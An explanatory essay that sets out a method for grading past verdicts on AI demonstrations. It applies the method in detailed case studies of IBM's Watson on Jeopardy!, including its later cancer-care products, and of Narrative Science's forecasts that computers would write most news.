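# How well experts and the press judged AI demonstrations of the 2010s

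## What was being judged, and how a judgment can be scored

An AI demonstration, or demo, is a public showing of an artificial intelligence system that its makers or contest organisers choose and stage. Eight of them drew wide attention between 2011 and 2020. IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and at about the same time the Chicago company Narrative Science was selling software that wrote short news reports from tables of data. In 2014 some of the judges at a contest in London mistook the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, and Google rebuilt its translation service the same year. In 2018 Google played recordings of its telephone assistant Duplex booking a haircut. OpenAI introduced the text generators GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

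Researchers, executives and journalists judged all of these demonstrations in public, often within days. They usually asked whether a demonstration was a trick or progress. This is a poor question because two people who answer it may be talking about different things.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company demonstrates a program that takes a photograph of the inside of a refrigerator and prints a week's menu. One onlooker says the program would fail on any food missing from its training photographs. This is a claim about the system, meaning what the program itself can and cannot do. Another expects the same technique to plan meals for whole hospitals once it has enough data. This is a claim about the method, meaning how far the technique will lead. A chef objects that no machine without a sense of taste can plan a meal worth eating. This is a claim of principle, which rules out success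 at a task without some named attribute. Critics of AI have more often named understanding or a body than taste. Finally, an analyst makes a dated forecast that one household in ten will let such a program do its shopping by 2020.

Different evidence settles each of them. Anyone with access to the program could check the onlooker's remark in an afternoon, though makers do not always grant access. The claim about hospital menus might take ten years to settle. The chef's claim is wrong if a machine without taste plans good meals, but the chef can still deny that the meals are good or argue that the machine has something like taste. To check the forecast, someone only has to count households after 2020 ends.

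The answers can also differ. The menu program's makers might have cherry-picked their results, trying two hundred refrigerators and showing the best twelve without saying so, and its method might still lead to far more capable programs. A sceptic who finds out about the other refrigerators is right to distrust the demonstration but has learned little about the method. An enthusiast who correctly sees promise in the method may wrongly credit the program with abilities that only its successors will have.

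### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

Where a forecaster states a probability, arithmetic can do most of the judging. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 percent, about 70 percent happen. A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

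Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

The Brier score therefore penalizes a confident forecast only slightly when it is right but heavily when it is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events. If nine happen, the score is 0.09. If only six happen, it is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50 percent to each. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where half of all events happen, someone who always answers 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but gives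 no information about which events will happen. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing the events that will happen from those that will not.

Most public verdicts on the demonstrations used phrases like "never" or "a long way off" instead of probabilities. If "never" is read as a probability of zero, the speaker gets a penalty of one full point if the event happens. But a speaker who privately meant 5 percent should get a penalty of only about 0.90, and one who meant "not in my career" might get none. The score would depend as much on the scorer's interpretation as on the speaker's judgment. Such verdicts can be graded, but they don't allow a strict test of calibration. The main exceptions are the answers of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016.

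### Grading the rest

Claims in ordinary words receive one of four grades. A claim is right if things turned out as it described. It is right in direction but wrong in date or method if, for example, the hospital menus arrive eight years late or through a technique unrelated to photographs of refrigerators. It is wrong if things turned out otherwise. It is too vague to grade if no outcome could count against it, as with "food will never be the same".

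Every claim gets two grades, one based on the situation three years after the speaker made it and one based on the situation in December 2026. The two grades often differ for claims about a method. A claim about a system concerns a program as it was at the time, so its grades should agree unless new facts about that program came out between the two dates.

The argument for grading a judgment twice is old. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, began his list of seven errors in predicting AI with the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, but it still distrusted the system through much of the 1990s and repeatedly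 came close to cancelling it. A grader in 1995 would have marked the original promise wrong, or at best late. By 2017, GPS receivers fitted into wristwatches and the signals helped to synchronise the American electrical grid.

### Three ways to grade badly

Anyone who grades a verdict from 2012 knows what happened afterwards. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether critics in the field's early decades would have convinced someone living then. He could only guess that the most substantial critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, would have been persuasive. The four grades avoid part of the problem of hindsight because they record whether a claim came true. Hindsight does more to distort judgments of whether a claim was reasonable when it was made.

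Bold predictions are repeated more often than cautious ones, sometimes without their context or on doubtful evidence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The line is often cited as an example of early hype, but Muehlhauser traced it to its source and found that the same passage went on to say that people would keep their advantage in jobs such as handling rough surroundings or serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Surveys are less quotable, but one from 1972 shows more caution. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists who answered it, only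 27 percent expected machines at the level of an adult human within twenty years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty. The verdicts of the 2010s that people still repeat were selected in the same way, so a tally of them gives no error rate for experts in general.

The remaining problem is that the meaning of "AI" changes. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* observes that once engineers can use a technique routinely, "everyone stops calling it 'AI.'" Its example is the hash table, a way of storing data for quick retrieval, which programmers once regarded as advanced AI and now use as an ordinary tool. A critic who redefines AI this way can never be proved wrong, because the definition excludes whatever machines manage to do. Sometimes, though, there is good reason to change the test. Some of the first AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess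 would have reached the core of human intellect. Programs later mastered chess with very little other ability, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. A grader can hold each speaker to the task as the speaker described it at the time, and treat a later change of test as a new claim.

### The techniques behind the programs

A claim about a method is hard to assess without some idea of the methods, and the eight cases need only a handful.

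A template is a sentence with gaps in it. A programmer writes "A beat B by N points" and rules for when to use it, and the software fills the gaps from a table of results. The software can only produce sentences that fit the templates the programmer wrote.

A chess program that uses search looks ahead through its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It gives the positions where it stops a rough score and picks the move that leads to the best of them. Brooks (2015) writes in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that by the 1970s computers were fast enough for search to overwhelm chess programs that imitated the way people say they think.

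A neural network consists of layers of simple units, modelled very loosely on nerve cells, with numerical weights on the connections between them. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors. For a long time this was practical only with two or three layers, and engineers had to prepare the input by hand. Deep learning uses networks with more layers, which learned to do this preparation themselves with the help of large data sets and server farms. In the roughly thirty years between backpropagation and deep learning, many researchers were sure the approach had no future. They were wrong, though Brooks adds that it would not have been surprising if they had been right.

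Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding success. For example, a program can play a game against itself an enormous number of times, while the training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can also generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far.

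Neural networks tend to improve as their makers give them more connections, more data and more computing time, and larger language models have been able to do tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. A blunder in a demonstration of a neural network may therefore disappear in the next, larger version without anyone having worked on it, while a template program will keep making the same blunder until somebody writes a new rule. An audience that sees only the output cannot tell which kind of program made the blunder.

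### Performance and competence

Audiences judge demonstrations using habits they developed by judging people. The third error Brooks describes in the 2017 essay is confusing performance, how well a system does the task being shown, with competence, the wider ability that a person who did the task equally well would have. Inferring competence from performance works well with people, as when we assume that a stranger who gives us clear directions in a foreign city can also explain how to pay on the bus.

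Brooks then turns to software that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who said that could also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old can play. The labelling systems of 2017 produced labels but could not answer questions of any kind. They were narrow systems, which each did one kind of task and had to be rebuilt or retrained to do others. Language makes the confusion worse. Brooks borrows Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words with many meanings, such as "learn", "read" and "understand". A research group shows that a program can do a small part of what one of these words covers, and the headline uses the word as if the program could do all of it.

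This was an accurate description of the systems of 2017, but it is of very little use as a guide to the method. General-purpose models in 2026 easily answer questions like the Frisbee ones about photographs. Brooks had been careful on this point two years earlier, when he wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to give neural networks a better grasp of spatial structure, or whether that work would reach a dead end.

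Brooks's argument also applies to failures, though he did not say so. In one of the essay's everyday examples, a shop assistant sends a customer looking for electrical fittings to the garden tools. The customer sensibly concludes that the assistant does not know the shop, and asks someone else. Among people, one foolish answer is good evidence of wide ignorance. But machine abilities do not come in the same bundles as human ones, so if success on one task is weak evidence of a machine's general ability, a foolish answer is also weak evidence of its general inability. Critics who collect absurd outputs to show general inability need as much support for that inference as enthusiasts need when they infer general ability from a success.

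### Who spoke in the press

Most people learned of the demonstrations through news reports, which were generally friendly in tone. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs on AI and robots from thirty years of the *New York Times*. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, and coverage rose steeply from late 2009. The ratio was similar in Denmark in 2025. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) coded 498 articles by headline and subheading, and rated 47 percent positive and 21 percent negative.

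The tone of an article doesn't show whose judgment it reports. The best count of sources for the 2010s comes from Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, examined eight months of reporting in six news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33 percent of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Government supplied about a sixth as many as industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, and 12 percent of all articles mentioned Elon Musk.

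Later counts vary more. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found that business people and scientists each made up about 30 percent of those quoted on text-generating AI in ten German newspapers between late 2022 and spring 2024. But among the speakers who counted as experts, 41 percent had the practical knowledge of people who build such systems, and only about 20 percent offered a researcher's account of how the systems work. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) counted interpretations of AI in eight Swiss, German, British and American papers from 2020 to 2022. Nearly 63 percent came from the journalists themselves, 13 percent from business and 12 percent from science. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 percent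 of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from early 2024 were from the commercial technology industry, but did not state how many articles the sample held. Scientists do not clearly outnumber business people in any of these studies, but the studies cover different countries and count different things, so they do not establish a trend.

An article's tone depends partly on whom it cites. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles that three leading American dailies published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Disappointment was more common in them than hype. But of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that cited no such people. Part of that gap may come from the choice of story, since a report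 on a new product will naturally quote its makers. About a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties still dwelt mainly on drawbacks, because the reporters added their own objections. That share was 38 percent at the *New York Times* and 7 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

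## IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! (2011)

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which three contestants race to press a buzzer and answer short, often punning clues on any subject. They gain a clue's dollar value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. In 2006 David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed building a machine to play it. In January 2011 Watson played Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another champion. The match aired over three evenings that February.

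### How Watson found an answer

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that generated many possible answers to each clue and then checked them. The team first adapted IBM's existing question-answering software, but it got only 13 percent of a sample of 500 clues right. Looking up answers in databases of facts worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues, so the team gave Watson a large library of encyclopedias, news articles and other text. Watson had no internet connection during play.

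Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and looked for a word naming the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. It then searched the library and extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results. A quick test cut these to about a hundred. Watson put each remaining candidate into the clue and searched for passages that supported the completed statement. More than fifty scoring programs rated this evidence using different methods.

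One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and a stored passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that compares grammar rates Nixon higher because he is the object of "pardoned." Other scorers checked dates and geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date scorer ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

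A statistical model trained on old clues then combined the scores into one confidence figure for each candidate answer, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the highest figure passed a threshold. If a clue is worth v dollars and the answer has probability p of being right, buzzing gains pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Watson's actual threshold also depended on the state of the game. In tests before the match, Watson could attempt 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right. Each answer had taken two hours on a single processor. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the finished machine used 2,880 processor cores and needed about three seconds.

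### The match and the Toronto error

Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. These totals exaggerate its lead in knowledge. When it was confident, Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound. The tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of Watson's ability than two televised games.

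Watson made its best-known mistake at the end of the first game. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both humans correctly wrote Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

Ferrucci explained afterwards that category names only weakly suggest the answer, so Watson gave them little weight. According to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, he said the words "U.S. city" would have counted for more if they had been in the clue itself. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, by a former colleague of the team, adds that the engineers had once used the category as a filter, which would have removed Toronto. They turned the filter off because so many categories are jokes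 that Watson got more answers right without it. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* noted other sources of confusion. Illinois also has a Toronto, and the Canadian one has a team in baseball's American League.

The New Atlantis (2011) pointed out that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports also knows that Toronto is not an American city. A person would rule out Toronto for that reason, but in Watson this fact was only one score among many, and the others could outweigh it. Watson's confidence estimate did work, though. The question marks signalled low confidence, which eWeek puts at about 30 percent and other accounts at less than half that. Watson had bet only $947, and Chicago was its second choice. It would probably not have answered an ordinary clue with so little confidence, but the final round requires an answer.

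### What people said in 2011

The philosopher John Searle responded in the *Wall Street Journal* under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" Warthen quotes the core of the argument in *Just FYI*. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for handling them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argued that Watson also only manipulates symbols by rule, so it understands nothing either.

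Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool* quotes the literary scholar Stanley Fish, who wrote that Watson did not come "within a million miles" of everyday human thought and was great television but nothing more. Boris Katz, a language researcher at MIT, was more measured, saying in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) that IBM had used known retrieval techniques but executed them far better than anyone else. He called the result "a great achievement" but "not yet the holy grail".

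The futurist Ray Kurzweil, also writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, viewed the win much more favourably. He took Watson's handling of puns and wordplay as a sign that computers were gaining command of human language, and stood by his earlier forecast that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029.

Jennings had expected shallow tricks, but he wrote in *Slate* that Watson's way of picking out key words, searching its memory for associations and checking them against the context "sounded just like mine". Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM* reprints that extract. Another extract, in Crisis Magazine's *The Humans Are Dead*, describes Jennings and Rutter as the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to "thinking" machines. Jennings and Searle described much the same mechanism without contradicting each other, since a person can play a quiz largely by association and still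 understand the clues.

Ferrucci gave the most useful assessment of Watson privately, to business colleagues within IBM. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), he warned them that the team had engineered Watson for a trivia game and that it might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. He recalled that this "wasn't the marketing message."

### The promise to medicine

IBM marketed Watson as a tool for hospitals. The day after the final broadcast, IBM (2011) announced a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance and said it expected the first commercial medical products in 18 to 24 months. John Kelly, IBM's director of research, said the two companies' technology could transform the everyday tasks of healthcare professionals. Eliot Siegel, a professor at the University of Maryland's medical school, which was helping IBM, told the Associated Press that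 in ten years an assistant like Watson would be a "completely accepted" part of practice. *After 'Jeopardy!' win, IBM program steps out* (Robertson, 2011) reported that Siegel saw one main obstacle, which was that a quiz clue has one correct answer, while a patient may have several possible diagnoses and a record full of conflicting information.

Headline writers ignored the obstacle. InformationWeek published *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* a little over a year after the match. DDNews' *IBM's Watson takes on cancer* later quoted an IBM executive as saying that Watson "could be cancer's biggest enemy", and Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, called health care the company's "moon shot".

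IBM did announce medical products in February 2013, just inside its deadline, but with the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York instead of Nuance. Making such products useful was much harder. In June 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had signed a contract for a Watson-based adviser that would read patients' records and suggest treatments and clinical trials. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) describes an audit that found MD Anderson spent $62.1 million over four years without putting the system into clinical use. CIO's *Texas hospital struggles to make IBM's Watson cure cancer* reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC.

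The auditors examined contracts and procurement and expressly gave no opinion on what Watson could do, although critics have often cited the audit as proof that it did not work. Lynda Chin, who led the project, called it "a success technically" in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. There is better evidence of technical trouble than the audit. Chin also said that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had thought. Partway through the project, the hospital changed its records software, and Watson could not read the new records.

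IBM's main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, worked differently from the quiz machine. The fullest account is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which the health news site STAT first published in September 2017. The product searched the literature only for articles to display beside its advice. The advice came from a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors, who trained the system on which treatments they preferred for which patients, not on whether patients had survived.

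Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson's cancer treatment recommendations in about 33 percent of cases and decided not to buy it. Elsewhere agreement reached 96 percent for some cancers. Agreement is weak evidence of quality, since Danish doctors may just treat patients differently from American doctors, and where agreement was high, the recommendations matched what doctors already thought. The strongest case for Watson came from a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where general doctors followed the advice almost every time. No independent study had tested whether patients anywhere did better.

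In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. The documents attributed these to training on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. STAT found no deaths resulting from the product's use.

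By then IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies that held medical data. It withdrew Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. MM+M reported that IBM's health division brought in nearly $1 billion but made no profit. In 2022 IBM sold the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### Machines that answer questions, by another route

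The product line's failure is weaker evidence against machine question answering than it seems, since Watson for Oncology made little use of the evidence-ranking that had won the quiz. That method had some success outside *Jeopardy!* In 2010 Ferrucci's team retrained it on a standard research test of factual questions, and its accuracy rose from 51 to 67 percent. But these questions also had short, definite answers. Medical text remained hard for every method of the decade. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that language software was "still incredibly worse than humans".

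Language models changed this within a few years. In 2011 Ferrucci had described the goal as the computer in *Star Trek*, which takes follow-up questions and asks its own. People have used computers this way every day since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, though some models in 2026 still often give confident wrong answers. A language model uses a single trained network instead of Watson's dozens of hand-built scorers. Many products still search for documents first, as Watson did, and then have the model read them.

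AI's medical results now far exceed Watson's. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system built around OpenAI's o3 model on 304 difficult published cases. The system had to request the patient's history and tests step by step, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed about 80 percent of the cases, against an average of 20 percent for experienced doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference material.

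A system that answers well on its own may not help the people who use it. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. When the researchers gave language models from 2024 the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than people who used other sources, partly because they did not give the models all the details. IBM had met a similar problem at MD Anderson, where much of the work was getting the patient's information into the system.

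Doctors have adopted newer AI tools anyway. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 66 percent of physicians said they used some form of AI in their work in 2024, most commonly for paperwork. Nuance, IBM's partner in 2011, now belongs to Microsoft and sells a note-taking assistant built on OpenAI's models. IBM correctly predicted that doctors would use AI but wrongly expected them to use Watson.

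### Whether Searle made a forecast

Searle's argument assumes that the machine answers perfectly. Its narrow conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot make it really understand. A machine that diagnosed every patient correctly would be no evidence against this. Unlike most claims about what machines cannot do in principle, Searle's named no task at which the machine would fail. Philosophers who reject the argument therefore need an objection that doesn't rest on the machine's performance. One such reply is that the man in the room is only part of a system, which may understand Chinese as a whole even if he does not.

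*AI prediction case study 3* tries to derive predictions from Searle's Chinese room argument anyway, by assuming that simulating understanding is harder for a machine that lacks it. If so, a team building AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than a team programming ordinary computers. That prediction has failed so far, since today's language models run on ordinary digital chips. But the mistake is in the added assumption, which Searle did not make and which fits badly with his thought experiment, where a person gives fluent answers without understanding them.

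Searle's claim is precise, but since no outcome could count against it, it still falls under "too vague to grade".

| Claim made in 2011 | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ferrucci: Watson is not an all-purpose answer machine | Right | Right |
| Kelly, for IBM: Watson's and Nuance's technology can transform everyday work in health care | Wrong | Right in direction, wrong in method |
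| Siegel, in Robertson: such an assistant will be accepted medical practice in ten years | Not yet due | Right in direction, wrong in date and method |
| Searle, in Warthen: Watson understands nothing | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |

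## Narrative Science and the forecast that computers would write the news (2011–2012)

In 2009 Kristian Hammond and Larry Birnbaum, computer scientists at Northwestern University, taught a class for programmers and journalism students. One group wrote StatsMonkey, a program that turned a baseball game's statistics into a short report. StatsMonkey's reports carried the byline "The Machine", according to Northwestern University's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*. The two professors founded Narrative Science in 2010, and by September 2011 the company had 20 customers. Lohr (2011), in *In Case You Wondered, a Real Human Wrote This Column*, reported that one customer, a publisher for the building trade, paid less than $10 apiece for 500-word articles on more than 350 local housing markets.

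Narrative Science's software had easier input than Watson, which had to interpret English sentences. The software worked from tables in which every column had a known meaning, so it only had to select the facts worth reporting and put them into words.

### How the software wrote a baseball report

Birnbaum, Hammond and two of the students described the procedure in a patent they filed in 2010, *System and method for using data and angles* (2013). The program first reads the box score, a table of each player's results, and the record of every play. It then calculates which facts matter. One of its measures is win probability, the chance, based on past games, that a team in a given position will win. If a hit raises the home team's chance from 30 to 75 percent, the size of the jump marks the hit as a turning point that belongs in the report. Other calculations look for broken records and missed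 opportunities.

The program next tests these results against a library of "angles", such as a rout, a comeback or a heroic individual performance. Each angle has conditions that the data must meet and an importance score, for example from 1 to 10. If two angles conflict, the program can keep the more important one. It then writes the story using the facts that met the angle's conditions.

The program produces sentences only at the end, using wording that people supplied. Boing Boing (2013) describes a team of "meta-writers", trained journalists who built the templates and compiled a vocabulary for each subject. The same result can therefore appear as a "come from behind victory" for one team's readers and a "heartbreaking last-minute defeat" for the other's.

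In the spring of 2011, Will Roberts of the University of Virginia pitched a perfect game against George Washington University, meaning that no opposing batter reached base. It was the first in American college baseball since 2002, but the account on George Washington's sports site did not mention the perfect game until the second-to-last paragraph. Writers at the sports site Deadspin assumed that a machine had written the account, but a person had. Narrative Science set out to produce a better account of the same game. NPR reported the result under the headline *‘Robot Journalist’ Out-Writes Human Sports Reporter*.

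A program can easily find a perfect game in a table by checking for 27 batters, 27 outs (three in each of nine innings) and nobody on base. Under the patent's scheme, that would trigger the angle of a heroic individual performance, with a high importance score. The software's first sentence credited Roberts with "a perfect game to carry Virginia to a 2-0 victory". Supporting facts followed, including ten strikeouts and the final out. The report then covered the losing pitcher, as baseball reports usually do, and finished with how Virginia scored.

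Deadspin conceded that the machine had written the better story. But this was a single game, chosen after critics had pointed out what the human writer had buried. That writer also worked for the losing side's site and may have had little wish to celebrate Roberts. Narrative Science's customers wanted the same kind of tact. *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?* (Blackman, 2012) quotes a *Wired* article describing how officials of the Big Ten college sports conference asked for stories that praised their players even in defeat. The engineers adjusted the software accordingly, and they also had it leave dropped balls out of its reports on children's games.

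### A Pulitzer in five years, and 90 percent in fifteen

Early verdicts on the writing were favourable. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Lohr that the quality was "quite good", as if a person had written it, though not an accomplished stylist. He also saw it as part of a wider trend towards more sophisticated software for understanding and generating language. An investor in the company called it "magic".

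Hammond told Lohr in September 2011 that a computer program would win a Pulitzer Prize, the leading American award for journalism, in five years, and added "I'll be damned if it's not our technology". Someone had earlier predicted that a program might win one within 20 years. Hammond hoped that combining the writing software with data mining would uncover unexpected correlations. Lohr pointed out that any such prize would go to the program's human creators.

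The other forecast appeared in Levy's *Can an Algorithm Write a Better News Story Than a Human Reporter?*, published in *Wired* in April 2012. Levy recalled asking Hammond at a small conference the year before what percentage of news computers would write in 15 years. Hammond tried to avoid the question, then sighed and answered, "More than 90 percent." The 15 years end in 2026 if counted from that conversation, or in 2027 if counted from the article.

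Both forecasts spread widely. Popular Science's headline, *Robot Journalist Will Snag Pulitzer By 2016, Predicts Robot-Journalist Programmer*, made clear that the forecaster stood to gain. Big Think's *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism* broadened the claim from writing news to journalism, which also includes interviews and investigations. Later accounts gave different deadlines. A *New York Times* passage quoted in Hudson Valley One's *I wrote this* (2015) reported Hammond's estimate that 90 percent of news "could be" algorithmic by the mid-2020s. A year later, Packt's *Why an algorithm will never win a Pulitzer* (2016) gave the period as 25 years.

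Others were sceptical. Digiday's *Reality check* argued that algorithms suited crime statistics, sport and finance but would struggle much more to produce compelling stories about films, art and people. It also reported that a Narrative Science preview of earnings at the retailer GameStop had drawn 62 views in a day on the *Forbes* website, while another recent story about GameStop had more than 20,000. Matt Waite, a journalism professor at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, called the excitement "overblown".

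Packt argued that people decide what an algorithm should treat as important, so if an algorithm did win a Pulitzer, the team behind it would deserve the prize. This is a reasonable view of who deserves credit, but it means no evidence could disprove the "never" in the title, because even if a program wrote every word of a winning entry, Packt could still say that its programmers had won.

### What AI has done for Pulitzer winners

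By February 2016, a few months before the deadline, Hammond was calling the prize a worthy but more distant goal. The *New York Times* article excerpted in Northwestern Engineering's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science* reported that the company had 70 customers, mostly in fields such as financial services and consulting. It had built its business outside the struggling news industry. Later that year, according to The Baron's *AI is already making inroads into journalism*, Hammond said that a machine would win "one day", so the forecast no longer had a deadline and could not be proved wrong.

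No program has won a Pulitzer, but people using AI have. The prizes have required entrants to disclose AI use since 2024, and in 2026 a record five winners and three finalists did so, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use*. They mostly used it to search large collections of documents. The Associated Press, for example, ran a language model over tens of thousands of leaked files on Chinese surveillance technology. The *Minnesota Star Tribune* had ChatGPT translate a diary written in imitation Cyrillic, and language experts checked the result. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, suggested that using AI to write and edit entries might be inappropriate. Hammond's hope of finding stories hidden in data was therefore closer to what happened than the forecast was, although reporters still did the writing.

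### Ninety percent of which news?

According to Levy, Hammond expected the amount of news to grow enormously, without reporters losing their jobs, as computers wrote cheap reports on events that no journalist covered. Stuart Frankel, the chief executive of Narrative Science, likewise told Lohr that the company was mostly doing things "not being done otherwise".

The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on which articles are counted. If people write H articles and machines write M, the machine share is M/(M + H). It reaches 90 percent when M is nine times H, which can happen even if reporters write as many articles as before. Narrative Science produced nearly 400,000 reports on Little League children's baseball games in 2011 and expected to exceed 1.5 million in 2012. The Associated Press, using a competitor's software, was publishing a little over 3,000 automated financial reports a quarter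 by 2015. Any count that includes a report on every children's baseball game will consist mostly of those reports, and Hammond never said whether they should be included.

The best count for newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and machine writing, about 9 percent in all. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7 percent. The researchers checked 100 flagged articles by hand, and only five disclosed the use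 of AI.

Adding 1.5 million Little League reports to this sample would raise the machine share from 9 percent to almost exactly 90 percent. This is only an illustration, because the sample covers just three months and doesn't include everything the papers published, but it shows how easily a choice about what to count could change the forecast from wrong to right.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, gives a much higher figure. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and averaged the results of three detectors. In the first quarter of 2026, 49.9 percent of new articles were mainly AI-generated. The share had stayed near half for over a year.

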